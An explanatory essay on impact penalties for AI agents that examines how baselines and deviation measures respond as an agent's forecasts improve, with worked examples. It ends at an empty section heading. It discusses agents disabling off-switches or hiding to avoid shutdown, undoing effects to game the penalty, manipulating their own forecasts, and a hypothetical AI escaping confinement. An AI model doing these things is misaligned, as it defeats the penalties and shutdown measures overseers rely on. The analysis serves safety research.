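# Impact penalties that change as an agent's predictive model improves

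## How an impact penalty depends on the agent's own predictions

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from the objective of an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The penalty grows with how much the agent's action changes the world from how it would otherwise have been. Researchers proposed it to prevent side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to. To calculate the penalty, the agent has to compare the world where it acts with the world where it doesn't. It has to predict both, because when it chooses, the first is still in the future and the second will never happen if it acts. The penalty therefore changes when the agent's predictions change.

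The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also scratch furniture or bump into people (both examples are from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments), and nobody can list every such harm. *Concrete Problems* suggested penalising "change to the environment" in general, so that the robot prefers the way of moving the box that disturbs least.

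Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea down in a form that most later work shares:

U = u − μR

Here U is the total that the agent maximises, and u is the task utility, which measures how well the agent does its task. R is the impact penalty, and its weight μ sets how much impact counts against the task; some papers write λ or β instead of μ. Armstrong and Levinstein give u an upper bound but leave R unbounded, so that no amount of task success can outweigh unlimited impact.

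Suppose that delivering the box earns a reward of 1, that the detour round the vase reduces this by 0.05 because it takes longer, and that breaking the vase makes R equal to 0.5. (Moving the box is also an impact, but it is the same on either route, so it is left out here.) With μ at 1, the straight line scores 0.5 and the detour 0.95, so the agent takes the detour. With μ at 0.05, the straight line scores 0.975, so the agent goes straight and breaks the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer this kind of trade-off to a ban on all irreversible acts, because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

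### Doing nothing, and three baselines

The penalty compares the agent's world with a baseline, which most designs build from a null action, written ∅ and defined as doing nothing. In Krakovna and colleagues' design, this action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest an empty string for a system that outputs text. Armstrong and Levinstein go further back and use the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give that event a real probability, they imagine sending the start signal through something like an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

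The inaction world is the course of events under the null action, and it need not be safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe an odd consequence for an agent driving on a winding road. It receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline is a crash.

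The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. The agent only has to remember that state, and the baseline works well in a room where nothing moves except the robot. Elsewhere the world changes by itself, and the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a toy sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and once the customer has eaten it, the starting state can't be restored. An agent with this baseline can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

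The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. This baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. In the inaction world the vase is broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step. The agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Undoing an effect only to reduce the penalty is called offsetting.

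*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. It replaces only the agent's latest action with the null action. The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent takes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing the rescue. This baseline handles delayed effects badly. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later and little seems to have changed. By the time the vase smashes, it would smash even if the agent did nothing, so the smashing has become part of the baseline.

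The usual fix is the inaction rollout, which simulates the future if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The agent compares a rollout from the state after its action with one from the state after the null action. This fix is incomplete. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in a wind that will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it shuts the door behind it.

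### Measuring the gap between two worlds

A deviation measure turns the difference between the two worlds into a number. One family compares chosen features. Armstrong and Levinstein would list millions or even billions of variables, as unrelated as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat worlds as the same when they agree on the whole list. This is coarse-graining. Writing V for one complete set of values, X for the event that the AI comes on and ¬X for the event that it does not, one of their penalties is

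R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

or the largest change in the probability of any such set. An agent that grabbed power could hardly avoid disturbing some of the variables. Nobody has to measure them, either: the AI makes its own best estimate of R.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, looks at what the agent can still bring about. Let reach(x; y) be 1 if the agent is already in state y, smaller the more steps it needs to get there from x, and 0 if it can never get there. With s for the current state, s′ for the baseline state and |S| for the number of possible states, the penalty is the average loss of access:

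d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0), summing over all states y

An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole. Breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable, so the penalty is larger.

Attainable utility generalises this from states to goals, using Q-values from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and does as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for every time step that ends with the vase intact, and each step of delay reduces a point's value by a tenth (a discount factor, γ, of 0.9). The Q-value of doing nothing now is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, because the robot can look after the vase from then on. The Q-value of smashing the vase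 is 0.

Turner and colleagues use a set of such auxiliary rewards, goals other than the task that serve only to measure what an action changes. They drew theirs at random, 30 by default. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅)|

with one term for each auxiliary reward. The vase reward adds 10 to the sum if the robot smashes the vase. In the full objective they divide the sum by a scale, usually the total of the Q(s,∅) terms, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards drop out. The bars mean that gains count as well as losses, which looks perverse until one thinks about shutdown. An agent that expects people to switch it off can improve its prospects on nearly every auxiliary reward by hiding, and a measure that counted only losses would let it hide for free.

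### Three forecasts inside one number

Suppose a cat is on the shelf next to the vase, and the robot again considers the straight line. To compute the penalty, it must predict what happens if it goes ahead, which here is an even chance of knocking the vase over. It must also predict the inaction world, which may differ from the current room because the cat has a 10% chance of knocking the vase over in the next moment. And it must describe or value both worlds, which requires knowing what an intact or broken vase leads to. If the vase reward is the same as above and the cat then wanders off, doing nothing is worth 9 and the straight line 4.5, so the penalty is 4.5. If the robot then learns that the cat is clumsier than it thought, and the 10% becomes 40%, the values fall to 6 and 3, and the penalty for the same walk falls to 3.

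Once the robot has acted in a house, nobody can check its forecast of what would have happened if it had done nothing, because events in the house happen only once. A simulator makes such forecasts checkable because it can be run again with different actions. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) describes a test for world models, the learned models that agents use to predict the results of their actions. The test runs a simulator with a planned series of actions and again with the first action slightly altered, then compares the difference between the runs with the difference that the model predicts.

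How much of a predictive model the agent needs depends partly on when it calculates the penalty. If it does so after acting, it can observe the result of the action instead of predicting it. The starting-state baseline then needs no prediction of inaction. The inaction baseline needs only a model of the null action, run forward from the start, and the stepwise baseline needs the same partial model, run from the previous step and through the rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the null action and left doing without one to future work. An agent that plans has to calculate the penalty for each action before taking it, so it needs a full model that covers everything it might do. Any scheme that compares the agent's whole future policy with inaction also needs a full model.

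The deviation measure can also require a full model. Reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent could do by any sequence of actions, and a model that only predicts what happens when the agent does nothing doesn't cover that. Krakovna and colleagues' agents start by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and add routes as they find them. With those starting values, the formula for relative reachability gives exactly 1/|S| for any deviation from the baseline state, whether it is a smashed vase or a single step to the left. The values for these two deviations start to differ only as the agent learns which states it can reach.

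An impact penalty does not require an explicit world model. The simplest agent in *Conservative Agency* learns its Q-values by trial and error, but a Q-value is still a forecast (of reward instead of states), and it misses some delayed effects. Suppose the agent has two time steps in which to disable its off-switch, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step for staying on. The Q-value of doing nothing assumes that the agent will maximize this reward from the next step, when it can still disable the switch. With γ at 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. A rollout that keeps the agent idle corrects this underestimate, and Turner and colleagues use a model to compute it.

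The penalty has been proven to converge as the Q-values converge. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and unlimited exploration, which a household robot will not have. It doesn't establish how the penalty behaves before it converges. Each penalty can also add up errors from two Q-values per auxiliary reward, or 60 Q-values for a set of 30 rewards.

### A formula with a changing model behind it

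Naiff and Goel divide the design of low-impact agents into a baseline problem, an impact measure problem and a world model problem. They write that no agent will ever have the true rules for how the universe moves from one state to the next, so it will compute both the baseline and the deviation from it with its own imperfect model, and that model will change. They worry that a measure that matches people's idea of impact under one model may stop matching it under a more refined one, and that an agent might alter its own model to believe its impact is low. They find the literature on both concerns lacking, and consider the world model problem as important as the other two problems.

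Work since 2025 has mostly not addressed this problem directly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) has an agent imagine the outcomes of its actions and penalises harmful differences between Q(s,a) and Q(s,∅), using the stepwise baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still summarises the side-effects literature as choosing a baseline and penalising deviations from it.

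*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closest. It defines a version of the attainable utility penalty that the agent computes from its beliefs about a partially observed world. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of the auxiliary goals between the agent's present belief and its belief after acting. Nayebi's null action leaves the world exactly as it is, so the agent does not have to predict what would happen if it did nothing, and changes it did not cause would count as its impact. Nayebi also proves that the chance of a safety failure stays below a constant times the error in the learned objective and in the planning. The proof uses a fixed bound on that error and does not examine how the penalty changes as the model improves. Because the penalty is defined in terms of the agent's own belief, the bound also does not measure how far that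 belief is from the truth.

Designers of capable agents probably cannot avoid this issue by leaving out the world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof that an agent able to pursue a wide range of goals must have learned such a model, even if no one built one in. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that training produces this model and engineers do not write it by hand. The designer fixes the formula for R, but its values depend on a model that keeps learning. The penalty for the robot's walk past the vase fell from 4.5 to 3 once the robot knew about the cat, though the formula stayed the same. Does better prediction generally make such a penalty tighter, looser or easier to exploit? And does an agent whose penalty depends on its own forecasts gain reasons to influence them?

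## What greater accuracy does to the size of the penalty

An agent's predictions can improve in at least three ways. The agent can get more information, as when the robot finds out that the cat is clumsy. It can make smaller errors with the information it already has, as when further training brings its Q-values closer to the true ones. It can also predict further into the future or in finer detail. Whether the penalty rises or falls depends on the kind of improvement and on the deviation measure. Particular measures do have definite answers, most of which follow from textbook results in probability.

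### The world that the agent never sees

Experience does more to correct the penalty's forecast for acting than its forecast for doing nothing, because the robot only observes the world in which it acted. Naiff and Goel distinguish counterfactual reasoning about how the world would look if the agent had never acted from causal reasoning about what will happen if it does nothing from now on. An agent can check the second kind of forecast by sometimes doing nothing.

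Agents in experiments do get this practice. In Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency*, the learning agent explored at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes, and the null action was one of its five options. An agent that picks evenly among five options does nothing about a fifth of the time, but it picks nine null actions in a row only about once in two million attempts. The planning agents in the same paper simulated inaction up to the ninth time step, but they had perfect models and didn't need to learn what inaction leads to. An agent without a perfect model would have to chain many one-step predictions, and their errors could build up.

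Improving the estimate for only one of the two worlds can make the penalty less accurate. Suppose the robot keeps a separate value estimate for each action, and at first estimates a 40% chance that the cat will break the vase, whatever the robot does. On the vase reward, standing still and walking round the vase are then both worth 6, so the penalty for walking round is 0, which is correct. After many walks the robot learns that the true chance is 10%, and it raises the value of walking round to 9. It has hardly ever stood still, so its estimate for standing still stays at 6. The penalty for a harmless detour is now 3, even though one estimate has improved and the other is no worse. If the robot instead used a single model of the cat for both forecasts, what it learned on its walks would correct both, and the penalty would stay at 0.

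### Two ways to compare uncertain futures

There are two natural ways to compare an uncertain future with another uncertain future, and they react differently to better forecasts.

The agent predicts how likely each outcome is if it acts and how likely each outcome is if it does nothing. Penalty A is the distance between these two probability distributions.

Penalty B is the expected distance between the two outcomes. For each way the world might be, the agent works out what would happen with and without its action and measures how much the two results differ. It then averages these differences.

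Armstrong (2012) drew this distinction in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a blog post in which he asked for help making such penalties rigorous. He recommended A, estimating each probability and then subtracting. Estimating the difference directly causes trouble with chaotic systems like the weather. If an AI suspects that switching it on will move a hurricane, it knows that the difference between the two worlds is large, even if it has no idea where the hurricane will go.

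Later work contains both types of penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, which takes the largest change in the probability of any set of values, is type A. Their paper also tries to define low impact as undetectability, with the agent estimating how far apart the two probabilities would look to a version of itself with unlimited computing power. This is closer to type B, because the agent can expect that version to see a difference that the agent itself can't. Naiff and Goel formalise the long list of variables with an expected distance between the two sets of values, which is type B. Their formula is therefore not a restatement of Armstrong and Levinstein's, and the two penalties respond differently to the same forecast.

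A storm shows how differently. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, each equally likely, and one of the agent's possible actions would send it to the other town. A forecast names the town that the storm will hit if the agent does nothing, and it is right with probability q. If the agent does nothing, the named town has a probability q of being hit. If it acts, that probability is 1 − q. The usual distance between two distributions, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it runs from 0 to 1. Here it gives

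A = ½(|q − (1 − q)| + |(1 − q) − q|) = |2q − 1|

For B, the distance is 1 if the storm hits different towns in the two worlds and 0 if it hits the same one. The action always changes which town the storm hits, so B is always 1.

| Chance that the forecast is right (q) | A | B | B from unpaired simulations | B from unpaired simulations, harmless action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
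| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For an action that is certain to divert a storm, A assigns no penalty if the forecast is worthless and the maximum penalty if it is perfect. Whether an agent should be penalized for effects it can't foresee is a separate dispute.

The last two columns show a practical difficulty with B. To calculate it properly, the agent has to pair each inaction world with the world in which it acts and the weather is the same. If it runs two simulations and lets each generate its own random weather, the storms will often land in different towns by chance. A harmless action then gets a penalty of 0.5 when the forecast is worthless, the same as the action that moves the storm. Better forecasts fix this and lower the harmless action's penalty. Reusing the same random numbers in both simulations also fixes it, provided that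 the model then produces the same weather in both. Penalty A needs no pairing. By a standard result about total variation, it equals the smallest value that B could take under any pairing of the two distributions.

### More information before acting

The storm is an instance of a general rule. Consider an ideal Bayesian, an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and that updates them correctly on new evidence. Before it acts, it is about to receive some signal z, such as a weather forecast, and it gives each possible signal a probability w(z). Write P₁ for its predicted distribution over outcomes if it acts and P₀ for the distribution if it does nothing. Its present beliefs are the weighted averages of the beliefs it would hold after each signal:

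P₁ = Σ w(z) P₁(z) and P₀ = Σ w(z) P₀(z)

The weights are the same in both sums, because the signal arrives before the action and the action can't affect it. Total variation is jointly convex, which means that the distance between two averages is at most the average of the distances:

D(P₁, P₀) ≤ Σ w(z) D(P₁(z), P₀(z))

The left side is penalty A before the signal, and the right side is the average of penalty A after it, so extra information never lowers A on average. This is because differences in opposite directions under different signals can cancel only while the agent doesn't know which signal is coming. The triangle inequality gives the same result for Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-difference formula.

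Information leaves B unchanged on average, because an expected value before a signal exactly equals the average of the expected values after it (the law of total expectation).

"On average" is important, because a particular piece of news can move either penalty down. The robot's penalty for walking straight past the vase fell from 4.5 to 3 when it learned that the cat was clumsy. Suppose its original 10% came from a one-in-four chance that the cat breaks the vase 40% of the time and a three-in-four chance that the cat never touches it. If the robot had learned that the cat was harmless, the penalty would have risen to 5. The average of the two results is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 5 = 4.5, the same as before. There was nothing to cancel, since the straight line makes the vase less safe with either cat. A rises on average only when the information tells the agent something about the direction of its effect,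 as the storm forecast does. (An agent that wants a low penalty might then prefer not to look at the forecast.)

Most actions have effects that depend on many unknowns at once, and in that case A can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, one commenter suggested thinking of a hurricane as the XOR of a million events. That means the hurricane happens if an odd number of those events happen, so changing any one of them creates or prevents it. An agent that changes one event therefore always changes the outcome, but it can predict how only if it has some information about every other event. If there are n other independent events and the agent can call each correctly with probability r, penalty A is

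A = |2r − 1|ⁿ

With n = 1,000, an agent that is 99% sure of each event has a penalty of about 0.000000002. At 99.9% the penalty is 0.14, and at 99.99% it is 0.82. If the agent knows nothing about even one event (r = 0.5), the penalty is exactly 0. Penalty B is 1 in all of these cases. The commenter thought that no realistic agent would ever be accurate enough for the penalty to rise steeply, because weather depends on an astronomical number of independent quantum events. This argument is weaker for systems with fewer unknowns, such as a company or a small group of people.

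Armstrong and Levinstein count the flat part of the curve as an advantage. They observe in a footnote that an AI will give similar probabilities in the two worlds to anything it has difficulty predicting, and that this helps separate small accidental impacts from large deliberate ones. This advantage comes from the AI's limitations, so it shrinks as the AI gets better at predicting.

### Information that changes what the agent could do

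The convexity argument doesn't apply to attainable utility, because information can change the value of doing nothing. A Q-value assumes that the agent does as well as it can afterwards, and an agent that knows more can do better. Attainable utility still resembles a type A penalty in that the agent estimates two values and then subtracts, and it behaved like one in the cat example.

Suppose a locked door opens with one of two equally likely codes, and the agent gets one try. An auxiliary reward gives 1 for getting through the door. The code is on a note that somebody is about to shred, so the agent can read it now or never. If it reads the note, it will get in, and the value is 1. If it does nothing now, it will have to guess later, and the value is 0.5. The penalty for reading the note is the difference, 0.5.

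If the agent already knows the code, reading the note is still worth 1, but doing nothing is also worth 1, so the penalty is 0. Learning the code beforehand lowers the penalty whichever code is right, and so lowers it on average, which can't happen with penalty A.

The same knowledge raises the penalty for a different action. If the agent jams the keypad, it can never get in, and the value is 0. The penalty for jamming is 0.5 if the agent would otherwise have had to guess the code. If it knows the code, the penalty is 1, because jamming destroys an opportunity that the agent was certain to be able to use. Under the same measure, the same improvement therefore removes one penalty and doubles the other. As an agent with this kind of penalty learns more, it should be penalized less for further learning and more for breaking things it has learned how to use.

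### Smaller errors

Everything so far concerned an ideal reasoner that lacks information. Real agents also make mistakes with the information they have. When those mistakes are random, removing them usually lowers the penalty.

Take an action that is harmless, so that its true Q-value equals that of the null action for every auxiliary reward. The agent's two estimates have independent errors that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is, on average, √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average penalty per auxiliary reward is

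√(2/π) × √2 σ = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

With 30 auxiliary rewards, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the summed penalty for a harmless action is about 3.4 when σ is 0.1 and about 0.34 when σ is 0.01, before the agent divides by the scale. Making the estimates ten times more accurate cuts the penalty to a tenth, although the action and the world are unchanged.

Adding more auxiliary rewards doesn't fix this. The formula takes the absolute value for each reward before adding, so positive and negative errors both count as impact instead of canceling out. If the designer averages over the rewards instead of summing, the penalty for a harmless action stays at about 1.13σ however many rewards there are, although it varies less from one action to the next as rewards are added.

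The null action pays nothing, since the agent subtracts its estimate from itself. Random error therefore works like a tax on doing anything at all. The tax is heaviest for actions that do least. If the true difference for some reward is 0, errors add 1.13σ on average. If the true difference is equal to σ, they add 0.40σ, and if it is 3σ they add only about 0.02σ. An agent with noisy estimates can still recognise a disaster, but it has trouble telling a small impact from none. When the noise goes away, harmless actions become cheaper and destructive ones cost about the same as before. That makes the penalty better at its job even though most of the penalties have gone down. (Individual penalties can also come out too low by luck, and a planner that searches for cheap actions may find those.)

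The figure of 1.13σ depends on the errors being independent, and in practice they often won't be. The same network may estimate both values, and the two actions may lead to nearly the same situation. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average penalty for a harmless action becomes

1.13σ × √(1 − ρ)

When the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.75, the resulting error in the penalty is half as large as with independent errors, and at 0.99 it is a tenth as large. If both estimates are wrong by the same amount, their errors cancel completely. Negative correlation increases the error in the penalty, up to 1.60σ per reward.

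So it matters whether training corrects both estimates together. Suppose all 30 pairs of estimates share their errors exactly, with σ at 0.1, so a harmless action has a penalty of 0. Training then removes the error from the estimates for the action but leaves the estimates for doing nothing unchanged. The average penalty rises from 0 to about 2.4, even though half of the estimates are now perfect and the other half are no worse. This is the same problem as in the earlier cat example, but across many rewards.

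Some errors are systematic rather than random. If the robot's model treats vases as unbreakable, it gives smashing one the same value as leaving it alone, and the penalty is 0. When the robot learns that vases can break, the penalty rises to 10. Correcting a systematic error like this raises the penalty for actions whose effects the model had missed, while removing noise lowers the penalty for actions that do little. Both reduce error, so a designer can't infer from a falling error rate alone whether penalties are rising or falling.

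*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) provides some early experimental evidence on badly learned values. It tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a game in which an agent moves through a large grid of living and dead cells and can easily wreck patterns it has no reason to touch. The agent first explored at random, and a small network used the agent's observations to produce a single auxiliary reward. The agent learned Q-values for that reward before it started on the task. With the default settings, it earned 98% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused just over half as many side effects.

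Side effects tended to increase when Turner and colleagues trained the agent on more environments, and usually increased when the auxiliary reward came from a more detailed encoding of the screen. More detailed rewards were harder to learn, which presumably made the agent's Q-values less accurate. Turner and colleagues also speculate that a one-dimensional encoding can't represent many environments, and that the resulting noise makes the penalty less meaningful. This fits the calculation above, in which noise hides small impacts. But the experiments changed the environments and the rewards as well as the accuracy of the Q-values, so they don't isolate the effect of error.

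### Finer detail and longer horizons

An agent can also improve by predicting things it previously left out. This finer detail never lowers penalty A when it is measured by total variation, because lumping outcomes together, as the coarser model did, can hide a difference but can't create one.

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula doesn't have this property, because it uses only the largest single difference. In the storm example with a perfect forecast, A is 1 by either measure. If the agent also predicts which street in the town will lose its roofs, with ten streets equally likely in each town, total variation is still 1, since the action still moves the storm for certain. But each complete description of the outcome, town and street together, now has a probability of 0.1 or 0, so the largest difference falls to 0.1. With billions of variables, each complete description could have a minuscule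 probability, and the largest difference might then be close to 0 even for a drastic change, unless the agent could predict nearly all of the variables exactly. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

Armstrong notes that a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is active in it, so almost every such world has a probability near zero in one of the two distributions. Total variation, which adds up the differences between the distributions, is then close to 1 whatever the agent does. Coarse-graining is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the chosen variables leave out the trivial differences.

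In an inaction rollout, a longer horizon can't increase penalty A if the agent compares complete states. Both worlds develop by the same rules after the first step, and by the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the total variation between them. If the agent compares only chosen features, the penalty can grow. For example, putting the vase on the conveyor belt moves it immediately but breaks it only later, so a penalty based on whether the vase is whole increases once the horizon is long enough to include the break.

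The choice of features to compare matters even more over very long horizons. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. An AI that could predict only the next century would not have this problem.

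Turner and colleagues tested the effect of looking ahead on agents with an attainable utility penalty. Their agent without rollouts disabled its off-switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. Their planning agent, which used rollouts, left the switch alone at the default weight of 0.67. The length of the rollout made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events.

They also varied the discount factor γ, which sets how much future reward counts toward the Q-values. With a low discount factor, the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving around. To see why, suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step for staying somewhere, and moving makes the agent miss one step of it. With γ at 0.5, the whole future is worth 2, so missing a step loses half of it. With γ at 0.996, the whole future is worth 250 and missing a step loses 0.4%, so in this case looking further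 ahead lowers the penalty for harmless actions.

In a test where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, performance was best with γ at about 0.996 and declined as γ approached 1. Q-values that cover a longer horizon take more experience to learn, so with the same amount of training they contain larger errors. Raising γ therefore extended the agent's forecasts but made them less accurate. Changes to an agent's predictions will often mix gains and losses like this, so knowing that it predicts better isn't enough to tell whether its penalties have risen or fallen.

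## The view that only foreseeable effects should count

Penalty A, the distance between two forecasts, ignores effects that the agent can't predict, and Armstrong and Levinstein think an impact penalty should ignore them. They argue that turning on an AI moves some particles, which disturb others, so the world drifts further and further from the one in which the AI stayed off. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong gives the example of a plant in his back garden. If it belonged to another species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions eight minutes later. Even thinking of the wrong name for the plant would move them. Naiff and Goel add that lifting a finger can change the weather, which can delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. If all these effects counted, every action would have an enormous impact.

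Some of these differences don't matter, such as whether the atoms of the US president are slightly further to the left. Others matter but still seem a poor reason to blame the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of that, and Alice wins. They say the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. Their solution is to count only the changes that somebody could predict from knowing that the AI was on.

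Counting only foreseeable effects makes sense for reasons beyond the breakfast example. An agent chooses by comparing the results it predicts, so an effect that looks equally likely after apricots and after biscuits can't help it choose between them. An agent that wants to do something drastic must also be able to predict how to do it. If an AI serves apricots in order to get Alice elected, its forecasts with and without the apricots must differ, and it receives a penalty for the difference. Naiff and Goel also want impact measures to focus on predictable effects, because people usually use "side effects" to mean effects that are predictable to some degree.

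### Twenty billion questions

Coarse-graining deals with the president's atoms by grouping worlds into cells and ignoring differences within a cell. Two worlds fall into the same cell if they have the same world vector, meaning the same value for every variable on the designer's list. The designer first has to divide continuous variables, such as air pressure, into ranges. The penalty R is the largest change that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any cell.

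A list of only two variables, whether the air pressure in Dhaka is above average and whether the Shanghai stock exchange closes up, has four cells. Suppose each cell has a probability of 0.25 if the AI stays off. An AI that raises the chance of a rising market to 90% changes the four probabilities to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, so R is 0.2. If another AI makes the market rise exactly when the pressure in Dhaka is high, two cells have a probability of 0.5 and the other two have 0, so R is 0.25. Comparing one variable at a time would miss this second change, because each variable alone still has even odds.

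The list can't include anything too closely tied to whether the AI is on. The AI's own electricity consumption would reveal this immediately, but the whole county's consumption could go on the list if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The definitions don't need to be exact. "The closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange" could mean the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry something else, and the formula would still work.

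Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables because the number of cells grows exponentially. Thirty yes-or-no variables already make more than a billion cells. They expect that each addition makes it harder for the AI to find a drastic plan that leaves the whole list undisturbed. They admit that an AI in control of the world could set every variable to whatever value it liked, so the list has to stop the AI before it gets that far. (As the previous section showed, a long list also shrinks the largest single difference, which works against them.)

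The designer's list has a clear advantage for an agent that keeps improving, because better sensors don't add variables to it. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 forum discussion, worried that heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules would dominate any penalty in the real world. The contributor suggested that this might not happen if the agent can't perceive such things, because states that differ only in their air molecules would then look the same to it. But that protection lasts only until the agent gets better sensors.

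### The cook who knows too much

The breakfast's effect on the election would still show up in a coarse-grained description of the world. The winner affects stock prices and much else, so a list of billions of variables would almost certainly include something that depends on the result. The breakfast counts as low impact only because the cook can't foresee the result. This is the lower penalty for limited foresight that Armstrong and Levinstein welcomed in their footnote.

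Some made-up numbers show how much the breakfast depends on this. Suppose that the winner of the election is the only variable, and that with the AI off the voter would have eaten biscuits. An ordinary cook gives this vote a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election, and thinks that apricots raise the chance of a vote for Alice from 50% to 51%. The penalty for apricots is then

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

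A much better forecaster knows that the other votes are tied and that the voter will choose Alice with 99% probability after apricots and 1% after biscuits. Its penalty for the same apricots and the same voter is 0.98, almost a million times as large.

Armstrong and Levinstein called the breakfast low impact because anything could have swung the election. That is just as true when the cook is an expert, but their formula does not treat the expert's breakfast as low impact. The formula is probably right, because a cook who knows which breakfast elects which candidate is choosing the winner, and most designers would want to discourage that. But the line between accidental and deliberate effects then depends on the agent's skill, so the same action can cross it when the agent improves.

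### A sneeze and a hurricane

In 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to coarse-grained penalties in the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He thought that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken. Paul Christiano, who later helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, answered that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task is worth at most 1, it won't accept a penalty above 1. The designer therefore only needs a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for massive nanotechnology and leaves some useful action worth taking.

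Yudkowsky replied that physics isn't stable enough for this, because even the firing of transistors in a sealed box would have larger and larger effects outside it. Christiano pointed out that the penalty depends on the AI's current beliefs. Moving electrons one way or another might well change the weather, but it would hardly change the probability that the AI gives to any particular event. (Christiano was the commenter who compared a hurricane to the XOR of a million events.)

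Yudkowsky then imagined a case in which the AI does know what its answer will cause. A researcher asks it whether a computer program ever halts, and it answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the researcher sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano answered that no realistic AI could know so much about the weather.

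A user called wedrifid suggested a case that doesn't involve the weather. The AI's answer amounts to the proof of a theorem, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The AI can predict roughly what people will do next from what it knows of psychology and economics. Yudkowsky agreed that a single predictable butterfly effect was enough to defeat the argument. His own example would have been an answer that predictably makes a researcher leave their partner, after which the AI goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

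Christiano fell back on a narrower design. The penalty would cover only the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators would destroy everything in the box except a short answer, which nobody would read until the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure still added, since all the safety seemed to come from the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer. Christiano said it was a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box, and that he had only wanted to show that shuffling electrons isn't a problem. He doubted that anyone could define a penalty for more useful tasks.

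Christiano was right about electrons and probably about sneezes. But wedrifid's example has only a few steps, and people already forecast technology and economics professionally. A forecaster could foresee effects of that kind once it improved enough.

### Poison with unknown victims

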